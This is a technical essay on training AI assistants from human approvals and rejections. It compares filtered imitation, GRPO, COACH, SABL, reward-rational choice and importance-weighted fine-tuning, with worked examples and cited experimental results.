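Filtered imitation discards every rejected draft, and one experiment suggests that this can make training much less effective. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained a small language model on sets of up to 100 counting problems with filtered imitation and with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO samples several answers to each problem and scores each by its *advantage*, which is how much better it did than the policy's average on that problem. Wrong answers therefore get negative scores whenever some of the others are right.

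GRPO scored 8 to 11 percentage points higher than filtered imitation on new problems, even though Chaudhry tuned only filtered imitation. Filtered imitation scored 66 to 70%, close to the model's 67% before training. One likely reason is that easy problems dominated the approved answers. In one set, hard problems made up a third of the problems but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept. On hard test problems, GRPO scored 41 to 58%, while filtered imitation scored 30% or less.

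The discarded rejections may not explain the whole gap. GRPO took fresh samples from the current policy at each of 300 steps, while filtered imitation sampled once, before training began. When Chaudhry gave filtered imitation three rounds of sampling, it recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points it had lost on one set of problems. The rest of the loss could come from discarding the rejections or from having far fewer rounds of sampling than GRPO.

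Xiong and colleagues resampled throughout training and found a much smaller gap. On three mathematics tests, filtered imitation averaged 52.3%, a policy gradient that also used wrong answers 53.9%, and GRPO 56.3%. Filtered imitation rose to 56.1% when the researchers corrected for slightly outdated samples and limited the size of each update. It also learned faster at first, but its answers quickly became less varied and GRPO overtook it. Wrong answers sometimes hurt performance, since training on problems where every attempt had failed made the policy gradient worse. The two studies used different tasks and models, but together they suggest that discarding rejections does little harm when a designer can keep collecting fresh approvals, and is much riskier when the store of approvals is fixed.

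Supervised training can also make use of rejections. *NFT* (2025) starts from the fact that the old policy's answers are a mixture of approved and rejected ones:

r × π⁺ + (1 − r) × π⁻ = π_old

Here r is the acceptance rate, π⁺ is the distribution of approved answers and π⁻ that of rejected ones. In the earlier example, the email assistant writes "Thursday" 50% of the time, "Friday" 40% and something else 10%. Suppose the user accepts 40% of its drafts, and 83% of the rejected drafts contain "Thursday", 17% contain something else and none contain "Friday". Solving the equation for π⁺ gives "Friday" 100% of the time, so we can find the right answer from the rejected drafts and the acceptance rate, without any approved examples. *NFT* uses this relationship to train the model on its wrong answers by ordinary supervised learning.

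Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *FRESH*, use a simpler rule. They take "bad" to mean that one of the other actions is best, and train the model to raise the combined probability of those actions. That probability can't exceed 1, so the rule avoids the runaway objective described earlier. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) keeps criticised answers in the training data and attaches the criticism to them. The model learns which answers go with which comments, and the designer then asks it for an answer that fits a favourable comment.

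### Copying the system's own guesses

Unlike an expert's demonstration, a draft by the assistant contains only what the assistant already knew. Who produced the training examples can matter more than whether the bad ones are filtered out. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) describes training a model on 19,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model R1, all with wrong final answers. The model scored 42% on a mathematics competition, compared with 53% after training on correct solutions and 10% for the standard version of the same model, so most of the improvement came from imitating R1, even when its answers were wrong.

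Filtered imitation has no such outside source, so it can only make the model's occasional successes more frequent. Reinforcement learning may not do much more. In Chaudhry's experiment, the untrained model already solved 98% of a sample of test problems when given 64 attempts at each, and GRPO didn't raise that figure.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) identifies a deeper problem with imitation, which it calls *self-delusion*. Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records don't include what the expert knew. The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

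Then the model has to choose for itself. It picks box 1 at random and predicts a prize with certainty, because box 1 has always led to a prize in its data, but the true chance is one half. Unlike the expert's choice, the model's own choice is not evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues express this difference in causal notation. The model calculates P(prize | box 1), the chance of a prize given that an expert chose box 1. It should calculate P(prize | do(box 1)), the chance of a prize when box 1 is chosen for reasons unrelated to the prize's location.

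The mistake can persist even when results contradict it. In a second example, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. When the model picks a machine and treats the choice as an expert's, it multiplies the odds that this machine is the best by 0.6/0.1, or six. If the machine then fails to pay, the odds fall by a factor of only three, so they end up twice as high as before the pick. In two of the three sample runs that Ortega and colleagues print, the model settled on a wrong machine. When it learned only from the payouts and not from its own choices, it moved towards the best machine in all three.

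An email assistant trained on messages by people who knew their schedules can make the same mistake. It guesses "Thursday" and then treats that guess as fact for the rest of the conversation.

Approval looks like a remedy because it adds the knowledge the model lacked. Ortega and colleagues propose a similar method, in which an expert who knows the hidden fact shows what they would have done at each point the learner reaches. The learner then trains on the expert's choice instead of its own. When an informed user approves a draft, they confirm that the model's choice matches the one they would have made.

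However, filtering can undo the repair. Suppose the model opens boxes at random and the designer keeps only the runs in which it finds the prize. In those records, whichever box the model opens contains the prize, and without the failures there is no evidence that it was guessing. The records look exactly like the expert's, so a model that learns to predict whole records will be just as overconfident as before.

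Douglas and colleagues kept a model's failed attempts in its training data in an experiment with a simulated padlock. The lock had 15 switches, and the last five digits of its code changed every time. The experts in the original training data knew the full code, and a model trained on their games predicted that the lock would open after its own guesses. The researchers then trained it further on its own attempts, with the failed ones labelled as failures. The gap between its predictions and reality, measured as a KL divergence, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate hardly changed (16.3% before, 17.1% after), because the model still had no information about the last five digits.

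Training that copies only approved actions can still include the failures as context. If the assistant's wrong draft and the user's rejection stay in the conversation, and the model learns to copy only the approved second draft, it gets an example of how to respond when its own guess was wrong. *Zephyrus-R1* allows for this by keeping runs in which the model made an error in its code and then fixed it. By contrast, when one task in a long run fails, *WEFT* (2026) restores the state before that task and tries again. This saves the earlier successful work but removes the failed attempt from the training data.

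Approval can't repair self-delusion if the user doesn't know the hidden fact either. If a user sends "Thursday" because it sounds plausible, they have approved a guess, which will appear in the training data as if it came from someone who knew the date. Giving the model the missing information is often safer. With the calendar in its context, the model no longer needs to infer the date from its own draft. Likewise, P(prize | box 1) and P(prize | do(box 1)) become equal once the prize's location is in the context.

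## The case for treating approval as a comment on the learner's behaviour

A user might send a stiff but accurate reply that the assistant drafted in its first week, then delete an almost identical draft in its third month. The two decisions are contradictory as rewards but consistent as comments on how the assistant is doing, because such a reply was better than the assistant's usual work in the first week and worse in the third month.

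On this view, a click is evidence about what the person wants, and the learner needs a model of how people give feedback in order to interpret it. Bayes' rule gives the general form:

P(goal | click) ∝ P(click | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the probability the system assigned to the goal before the click. P(click | goal), the model of the person, is the probability that someone with that goal would click this way. The Advise algorithm described earlier is a simple case because its model of the person is a single number, the reliability C. Other models also account for what the learner was already doing, the person's habits, and the other responses the person could have given.

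### Feedback relative to the current policy

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, proposed that human feedback resembles an action's advantage over the policy's average:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward expected after taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy might take. The proposal is based partly on an experiment, covered in a later section, in which people praised or criticised the same step by a virtual dog depending on its earlier behaviour.

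Suppose the assistant has three possible replies to a client, which are worth 0 (poor), 5 (passable) and 10 (excellent) to the user. As a novice, it writes the poor reply 80% of the time and the passable one 20%, so V is 1. As an expert, it writes the passable reply 5% of the time and the excellent one 95%, so V is 9.75. A user whose feedback equals the advantage would give these scores:

| Reply | Worth | Score for the novice | Score for the expert |
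|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | −1 | (never written) |
| Passable | 5 | +4 | −4.75 |
| Excellent | 10 | (never written) | +0.25 |

A fixed reward model, such as TAMER's, predicts a single score for each reply. If it averages the user's scores over 100 drafts from each period, the passable reply gets 20 scores of +4 and five of −4.75, for an average of +2.25. The excellent reply averages only +0.25, so the model ranks the passable reply higher, and an assistant that maximises the predicted score will go back to writing it. Filtered imitation does less damage, but it would copy the 20 passable replies from the novice period along with the 95 excellent ones, raising the share of passable replies from 5% to 17%.

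The error is also smaller if the user can only accept or reject. The excellent reply then has an acceptance rate of 100% and the passable one 80%, so the ranking is right. But 80% still makes the passable reply look good, even though the user now rejects it every time.

MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), is the policy gradient from the section on reward, with the person's feedback f in place of the reward r. COACH treats this feedback as an advantage, which already takes an action's later consequences into account, so it doesn't add up future feedback and creates no incentive for positive reward cycles. An advantage also applies only to the policy the person was watching, so COACH needs on-policy data and doesn't store feedback in a reward model.

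If f equals the advantage, these updates converge to a policy that no small change can improve. The same holds if f equals Q, because Q differs from the advantage only by an amount that doesn't depend on the action, and this doesn't change the average update. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence under advantage feedback for a variant called E-COACH.

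Real feedback only approximates the advantage. People can't see the policy's probabilities and have to estimate them by watching the learner. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a version of COACH in which feedback can only be −1, 0 or 1, so it gives the direction of each change but not its size.

One practical benefit is that a trainer can gradually stop praising an action without the learner unlearning it. As the learner adopts the action, V approaches the action's Q and the advantage shrinks to zero, so the model predicts that the praise will stop. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to train a wheeled robot in five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned only three of them and tended to forget behaviours it had learned earlier.

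They also built a test that made TAMER forget a learned behaviour every time. The trainer gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball, then trained it to move forward near a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once, and it moved forward. One reward was less than the burst TAMER had learned to predict, so TAMER lowered its estimate of the reward for staying still. With COACH, any reward for an action strengthens that action. These tests show that COACH can work on a real robot, but the trainer was one of the paper's authors, so the tests don't show how well it works for people who don't know the algorithm.

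### What silence means

COACH changes nothing when the trainer is silent. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, argue that silence can be as informative as a click if the learner knows the trainer's habits. In their model, the trainer judges whether an action was right and gets this wrong with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with probability μ⁺ if the action seemed right and μ⁻ if it seemed wrong. The probability of silence is

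- after a right action, (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻;
- after a wrong action, εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻.

Suppose a programmer watching a coding assistant work never praises a step (μ⁺ = 1), says nothing about 20% of the steps she thinks are wrong (μ⁻ = 0.2) and misjudges one step in ten (ε = 0.1). She is then silent after 92% of right steps and 28% of wrong ones, so each silence multiplies the odds that a step was right by 0.92/0.28, or about 3.3. If the odds start even, one silence raises the probability that the step was right to 77%, and three silences on the same kind of step raise it to 97%. An interruption is nine times as likely after a wrong step as after a right one.

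A colleague with the opposite habit praises 80% of the steps that seem right and never objects. Each silence from him divides the odds that a step is right by 3.3, and three silences lower the probability to 3%. If a trainer is equally likely to stay silent whether a step is right or wrong, silence carries no information.

Loftin and colleagues built two learning algorithms on this model. SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) requires the designer to specify the trainer's habits, while I-SABL infers them from situations where explicit feedback has already shown which action is right. If the trainer usually praised right actions in those situations and gave no feedback on wrong ones, silence elsewhere probably means disapproval.

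In online tests of the algorithms, people trained an animated dog to chase away rats that approached from 12 points around a field. In the first study, SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treated feedback as numerical reward. This version of SABL ignored silence, so its lead can't have come from interpreting silence. Part of the lead may have come from how the algorithms handled repeated key presses. SABL counted only the last press for each action, which let trainers correct a slip, while the other algorithms added all the presses together.

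The second study tested the use of silence more directly. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues report in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* that I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. Most of the participants had trained dogs, and people with that experience more often rewarded right actions and ignored wrong ones, a habit that makes silence informative. With simulated trainers who gave balanced feedback, I-SABL did about as well as SABL, so inferring the trainer's habits did little harm when there was nothing to gain from it.

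### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

COACH and SABL each model one kind of feedback. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a single model for many kinds. It treats whatever the person does as a choice from a set of options C, some of which may be implicit. A "grounding" function ψ translates each option into something the system could do, because a click has no reward of its own but a draft does. People choose better options more often, but not always:

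P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in C. β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and when β is large, the person almost always chooses the best. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that people settle for an option that is, on average, close enough to the best.

| Response | Options | What the choice stands for |
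|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | Accept, reject | Accept: the draft. Reject: the draft the person expected |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have demonstrated | The demonstrated output |
| Correction | Every change the person could have made | The draft with that change |
| Off switch | Switch off, do nothing | Stopping there, or carrying on as planned |

For an accept button, then, the set has only two members. A rejection stands for the draft the person expected, which may exist only in the person's mind. The probability of acceptance is

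exp(β × r(draft)) / [exp(β × r(draft)) + exp(β × r(expected))].

In the earlier example, suppose that β is 0.5 and that the user expects a draft's worth to equal the assistant's current average. The user then has an 88% chance of accepting the passable reply when the novice writes it and a 9% chance when the expert does. Jeon and colleagues' model thus reproduces the pattern that COACH relies on, because the draft's advantage is its worth minus the expected worth.

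The formula also shows why preference pairs are more robust than single approvals. When the user chooses between two drafts, they compare them only with each other, so their expectation drops out of the formula. A comparison from the first week therefore still holds in the third month, as long as the user's tastes haven't changed.

For a pair, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as the common way to model people's preferences between language-model answers. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) presents a method that also tracks the system's remaining uncertainty and selects the pairs expected to be most informative for people to compare. After training on 1,400 comparisons, its reward model predicted preferences on 500 new prompts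 more accurately than the standard method did.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses the same formula to simulate the people giving feedback. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback scores two answers, and the simulator picks one at random with probabilities given by the formula. The simulator can't show how a training method would perform with users whose standards rise, because its scores stay fixed. The language-model methods in these works use the simplest form of the choice model, in which the person sees both options. They don't account for users' changing expectations or for what a user's silence implies, both of which matter for an accept button.

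Treating all responses as choices also lets a designer combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, provided that each response depends only on what the person wants. The system can then work out which kind of feedback to ask for next. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, demonstrations were the most informative at first and comparisons later. The kind of response a person chooses is informative too. If the email program offers "send", "edit" and "delete", a user who deletes a draft has decided that it wasn't worth editing.

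### Why a learner should treat praise as information

The models above describe how people give feedback. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) discusses how a learner should use it. The paper distinguishes reward, which is part of an experience, from value, which is a prediction of the rewards an action will lead to. Eating honey is rewarding, while opening the jar is valuable only because it leads to eating the honey. The paper argues that a learner does best to take praise as information about value, and gives three reasons.

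One reason to treat approval as a comment on the learner's behaviour is that the lesson lasts after the person giving approval has gone. Suppose a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares in order to be praised, she has no reason to continue once he leaves. If she takes the praise as a sign that sharing leads to something good, such as lasting friendships, his absence gives her no reason to stop.

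Treating praise as information also makes teaching easier, because it avoids positive reward cycles. If praise is treated as reward, a trainer who praises a pigeon for each step towards a button must also punish each step away, or the pigeon can keep collecting reward by stepping back and forth. Longer tasks create more such loops for the trainer to foresee.

Finally, the learner can draw conclusions about actions that nobody has judged. Suppose a mother scolds her toddler for climbing on a chair from which he could reach a shiny object on the counter. She knows the object is a knife. If the child treats the scolding as information about value, and not only as a punishment for climbing on the chair, he can ask why climbing on it is bad and conclude that he should also stay away from the counter and the object. Similarly, a coding assistant whose user rejects a command to install a package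 could infer that the user also objects to the steps that depend on it.

This last reason is the strongest for software. A designer can make lessons last by freezing the policy when training ends, and can prevent loops by setting the discount factor to 0. Neither measure helps the assistant infer why the user rejected the package. But that inference requires a model of the user's plans and beliefs, which is much harder to build than a table of rewards.

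Ho and colleagues' argument also depends on the person meaning to teach. They point out that a learner has to distinguish feedback from other pleasant or unpleasant reactions, such as children's laughter when a classmate passes gas. Someone who clicks "send" mainly wants to send an email, but Jeon and colleagues' model can still use the click, because a choice can reveal what someone wants even if they didn't intend to communicate anything.

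Ho and colleagues disagree with Loftin and colleagues about silence, which Ho's group describes as "not, itself, a signal". That description fits a father who has left the room, since his silence has nothing to do with what his daughter does next. Loftin and colleagues' position fits the programmer when she is watching and usually objects to mistakes, because her silence then depends on what the assistant did.

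### When the model of the person is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that an assistant with a wrong model of the person can confidently draw false conclusions from good feedback. If it mistakes the programmer who only objects for one who only praises, it will conclude after three silences that a correct step was wrong. Loftin and colleagues themselves warn that wrong assumptions about a person's habits can severely degrade learning.

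The assumed set of options can be wrong too. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice the cheaper pack beside them. If a robot assumes she saw both, it concludes that she likes flashy packaging and high prices. An email assistant would make the same mistake with a user who sends a clumsy draft from a phone because editing it there is too awkward.

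Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in small grid worlds. When the robot's list was merely missing some of the person's options, the robot tended to become overconfident. Results were worst when the two lists only partly overlapped and the best option was missing from the person's list. In the extreme case, the robot mistook the person's choice for the worst possible one and learned the opposite of what the person wanted.

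The formula for an accept button doesn't account for people who approve without reading. With β = 0, it predicts that they accept half of all drafts, but they accept nearly all of them. If a user approves 97% of drafts without reading them, the formula gives β × (r(draft) − r(expected)) = log(0.97/0.03), or about 3.5, which makes inattention look like strong satisfaction.

Mathematical results support both the objection and a reply to it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. However, their proof uses a contrived person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the data. Under a further condition, they prove that

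average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL(person, model).

The KL divergence measures how far the person's behaviour is from the model's predictions, and c is a positive constant. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error, so better models of people bring more reliable conclusions. The condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that a person who already prefers an option never switches to another when that option becomes more rewarding. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks this condition, but many natural biases satisfied it in their experiments. Their results concern demonstrations, so they are only indirect evidence about approvals.

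Another reply is that every designer has to assume some model of the person. A designer who treats approval as a fixed reward assumes the user's standard never changes, and one who copies approved drafts assumes users approve only what is right. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which wrongly modelling the person as noisily rational did far more harm than the person's biases did. For example, someone who looks only a few steps ahead may walk to a nearby reward without noticing a bigger one further off. A learner that assumes normal foresight infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

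It is hard to limit the damage from a model of the user that is probably wrong. Loftin and colleagues propose inferring the trainer's habits or, more cautiously, assuming balanced feedback, which ignores any information in the trainer's silence but never misreads it. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should fall back on a safe policy whenever a person does something its model rules out. That check can't work for an accept button, because the model allows for both possible clicks. A designer could instead test how well the model predicts users' next clicks, but accurate predictions wouldn't show what the clicks mean, since a delighted user and one who has stopped reading may both approve 97% of requests.

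## When reward learning and imitation give the same result

Rewarding a model for approved drafts and training it to imitate those drafts may be the same procedure. This depends on how large the rewards are, how old the feedback is and how long the model trains on each batch of drafts.

### A single training step

Let p(a) be the chance that the user approves action a in a given situation, and suppose that an approval earns 1 and a rejection 0. The policy gradient multiplies ∇ log π(a), the direction that makes action a more likely, by the reward. The policy produces action a with probability π(a), and the user approves it with probability p(a), so the average step is

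Σ π(a) × p(a) × ∇ log π(a).

Now suppose the designer instead deletes the rejected drafts and imitates the rest. Imitation moves the parameters along ∇ log π(a) for every draft in the training set, and a draft of type a enters that set with probability π(a) × p(a). The average step per draft produced is therefore the same sum. Multiplying a rejected draft's gradient by a reward of zero has the same effect as deleting the draft. If the designer averages over the approved drafts only, the sum is divided by the overall approval rate, which changes the length of the step but not its direction. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) points out this equivalence for an algorithm it calls "1–0 Reinforce".

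Suppose an assistant has three stock replies. It writes A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and users approve them 50%, 80% and 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 drafts, users approve 300 of A, 240 of B and 90 of C, and both procedures train on those 630 drafts with equal weight. If each reply has its own adjustable score, the average update to that score is proportional to π(a) × (p(a) − 0.63), where π(a) is how often the assistant writes the reply and p(a) is how often users approve it. This gives −0.078 for A, +0.051 for B and +0.027 for C. C has the highest approval rate, but B's score increases more because the assistant writes B more often.

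The equality holds as long as the designer samples new drafts from the current policy before every step. With exact averages and enough steps, both procedures end with the assistant always writing C.

### One round, and k rounds

In practice, designers who use filtered imitation usually take many steps on one batch before collecting another. If the model fits the approved drafts perfectly, a round gives

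π₁(a) = π_start(a) × p(a) / Z,

where Z is the starting approval rate, 0.63 in the example. This policy is also the exact answer to a reinforcement learning problem, in which the reward is log p(a) and there is a KL penalty of weight 1 for moving away from the starting policy. The quantity to maximise is

Σ π(a) log p(a) − Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π_start(a)].

Combining the two logarithms gives

−Σ π(a) log [π(a) / (π_start(a) × p(a))].

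By the definition of π₁, the product π_start(a) × p(a) equals Z × π₁(a). Substituting it leaves

log Z − KL(π, π₁).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π₁. The maximum is therefore at π₁, the policy that one exact round of filtered imitation produces.

After k rounds, each reply's probability is proportional to π_start(a) × p(a)ᵏ. The same algebra, with k log p(a) as the reward, shows that this policy maximises k Σ π(a) log p(a) − KL(π, π_start). Dividing this objective by k makes the reward log p(a) and gives the KL penalty a weight of 1/k, so each extra round has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

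| Rounds | KL weight | A | B | C | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 63% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 67% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 71% |
| 5 | 1/5 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 80% |
| 10 | 1/10 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 85% |
| 20 | 1/20 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 88% |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 90% |

Reply C doesn't overtake B until the tenth round. A designer who stops after two rounds has chosen a fairly strong penalty on moving away from the starting model, perhaps without knowing it. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on web-browsing agents, makes the same point informally when it describes the limit on the number of rounds as the only such penalty in filtered fine-tuning.

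If users always approve some replies and always reject the others, one exact round removes every rejected reply, and further rounds change nothing. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is the closest to the starting policy, in KL divergence, of all policies whose replies are never rejected.

### Penalising rejections

Giving rejections a reward of −1 instead of 0 doesn't change the average direction of the update, even though imitation has no way to express a negative reward. Rewards of +1 and −1 are rewards of 1 and 0 doubled, minus 1. Doubling the rewards only doubles the length of the average step. Lambert shows that subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all actions always sum to 1, so the effects of a constant reward cancel out.

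By the same reasoning, rewarding only approvals and penalising only rejections have the same average gradient, because raising the chance of approval by one percentage point lowers the chance of rejection by one percentage point. This argument fails if the system can do something that gets neither response, such as showing nothing, as Cursor can.

Real training works from samples, however, and there the two halves behave very differently. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, whose main finding came up earlier, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem per batch. On the test problems, the success rates in percent were:

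| Training | One attempt | At least one success in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 |
| Both, with right answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 |

The averages are equal in theory, so the difference must come from sampling and from details of the training procedure. Eight attempts are a tiny fraction of the solutions the model could write. Rewarding a right answer makes that solution more likely and all others less likely, including other right ones. This happens on nearly every sample even when the model almost always succeeds. Penalising wrong answers doesn't suppress right ones, and the updates stop when the model stops making mistakes. The last row of the table suggests a practical compromise.

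*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that, during a critical phase of training, one more negative example can improve accuracy ten times as much as one more positive example. It also supports the earlier finding that models learn the most from near misses, such as an email with one wrong date.

### Three methods on the same human feedback

Few experiments compare the methods on identical feedback from people. Chen and colleagues come closest, with the shape-selection game described earlier. In the first round, all their systems learned from the same set of games, played by a starting model that won 31.4% of the time. In later rounds, each system learned from its own games as well. The language model that judged the players' messages used either two labels (approval or rejection) or three (with "neutral" added). These were the success rates after one round, in percent:

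| Method | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered imitation | 55.1 | 55.8 |
| Policy gradient | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| KTO | 45.1 | 50.0 |

Each figure comes from about 330 games, so chance could easily produce a gap of five points. Filtered imitation and the policy gradient are close to a tie, as the first derivation would suggest. An approval gave a reward of 1 and a rejection only −0.1, and the researchers shrank the penalty further as the model became less likely to repeat the rejected action. Their policy gradient was therefore filtered imitation with a small correction for rejected actions.

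The table also suggests that the correction may have failed to help partly because the language model misread some approvals as rejections. These mistakes made up about 15% of the labels in the two-label version, while the opposite mistake was very rare. Once the model could label unclear messages as neutral, the two methods that use rejections gained 5 to 7 points, while filtered imitation hardly changed. These gains, too, could be due to chance, but they fit this explanation.

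By the third round, filtered imitation reached 78.7% with two labels and 74.0% with three, compared with 70.7% and 70.3% for the policy gradient and 46.9% and 66.1% for KTO. KTO may have been at a disadvantage because it continued from the previous round's model, while the other methods trained from scratch each time.

### Feedback on an older policy

The first derivation requires drafts from the current policy. If the drafts come from an older policy, π_start, the average imitation step is Σ π_start(a) p(a) ∇ log π(a), while the policy gradient has π(a) in place of π_start(a). A designer can restore the equality by multiplying each approved draft's gradient by π(a)/π_start(a), its *importance weight*.

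Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show what happens without the weights. For any positive number x, x ≥ 1 + log x. Setting x to the importance weight gives

approval rate of π ≥ Σ π_start(a) p(a) [1 + log (π(a)/π_start(a))].

Imitating the stored approvals maximises the right-hand side, which is a lower limit on the approval rate. The two sides are equal at the start and diverge as the policy changes. In the three-reply example, after one exact round the limit is 65.0% and the true approval rate is 67.1%. For a policy that writes C 98% of the time and A and B 1% each, the true rate is 89.5% but the limit is −121%, so imitation on the first batch will never lead to that policy. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* concludes that a model trained without negative examples can make only limited progress before the designer has to collect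 new samples.

To fix this, Qin and Springenberg apply the importance weights during training. They give the example of a choice between two levers, one that succeeds 50% of the time and one that always succeeds. A model that starts by pulling each equally often and imitates the successes once will pull the better lever two-thirds of the time, for an average success rate of 83%. With the weights, it learns to pull the better lever every time. The weights make the stored successes resemble those the current policy would have produced, so training on them approximates further rounds of imitation without new feedback. The weights can also amplify chance results, so Qin and Springenberg limit their size. Without a limit, a poor reply that happened to earn two approvals in a small batch would gain more and more weight.

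They tested the method by training a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 selected solutions. It scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% after ordinary imitation, and 64.1% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 60.6%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the first gain amounts to three more correct answers. A different model had written the solutions, and they did not have its probabilities, so the weights were only approximate. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026) report that a related method, which weights each word by the probability the model gives it, improves some kinds of reasoning but is unstable on other tasks.

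When practical, collecting fresh samples during training is more reliable than using fixed batches. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trained a model to give shorter answers, using the same imitation objective on both kinds of data. With new samples at every step, the answers quickly became shorter and stayed accurate. With fixed batches and a matching amount of training, they became only slightly shorter and much less accurate. The paper concludes that fresh data matters more than the choice between a reward and an imitation objective.

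### Why fresh data protects old skills

A model that learns a new task often gets worse at others, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Many researchers have found that reinforcement learning causes less of it than imitation does. Shenfeld and colleagues asked whether the cause was the fresh data or the use of negative examples, since ordinary imitation has neither. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on science questions with four methods:

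| | No negative examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh data | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Fixed data from outside | Ordinary imitation | SimPO, a method for preference pairs |

The two methods with fresh data preserved old skills about equally well, and the two with fixed data did worse. This is strong evidence against the view that negative examples are what protects old skills. Filtered imitation therefore preserves them about as well as reinforcement learning does, provided the designer keeps resampling.

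The researchers trace forgetting to how far the policy moves on the new task, measured by KL divergence. They tested this with a small image classifier for which any even digit was a correct answer to a picture of an even digit, and any odd digit to a picture of an odd one, so many different policies could be perfectly correct. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment, and for 71% in language models. They then calculated which correct labels would require the smallest change from the starting policy. Imitating those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Forgetting depended on which correct answers the model learned to give, and fresh sampling tends to select answers it was already likely to give.

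*Retaining by Doing* (2025) supports the same conclusion but complicates the theory. Imitating answers generated only by the initial model caused severe forgetting, while repeating the process with updated models caused little or none. Yet Shenfeld and colleagues proved that an exact round of filtering on the initial model's answers makes the smallest possible change, so it should cause little forgetting. The forgetting probably occurs because real rounds are far from exact, and a model that trains repeatedly on a limited batch also learns the accidental features of those answers.

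*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows mathematically how this can happen even when every example is correct. In its simple classifier, the demonstrations for each task have a preferred style as well as the right meaning. Fitting the style can shift the boundary between meanings and spoil earlier predictions. Exact policy gradients avoid this if the model starts with no preference between styles, because the reward doesn't favour any of them. An email assistant that copies one user's approved drafts could similarly learn to favour exclamation marks, which would affect its other writing.

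### Raw approval instead of its logarithm

The second derivation requires a reward of log p(a), but most designers would use p(a) itself. With a KL penalty of weight 1, that reward gives probabilities proportional to π_start(a) × exp(p(a)). In the example these are 0.52, 0.35 and 0.13, a smaller change from the starting probabilities than one round of filtered imitation produces (0.48, 0.38 and 0.14).

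The gap is small because users approve all three replies fairly often, and log p is close to p − 1 when p is near 1. The gap is much larger for hard tasks. If users approve one draft 1% of the time and another 2%, a round of filtered imitation doubles the odds in favour of the better draft. The raw reward raises those odds by only 1%, because the approval rates differ by one percentage point. A designer can compensate with a weaker penalty, and as the penalty disappears, both rewards lead to the draft with the highest approval rate.

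### Models that cannot represent the answer

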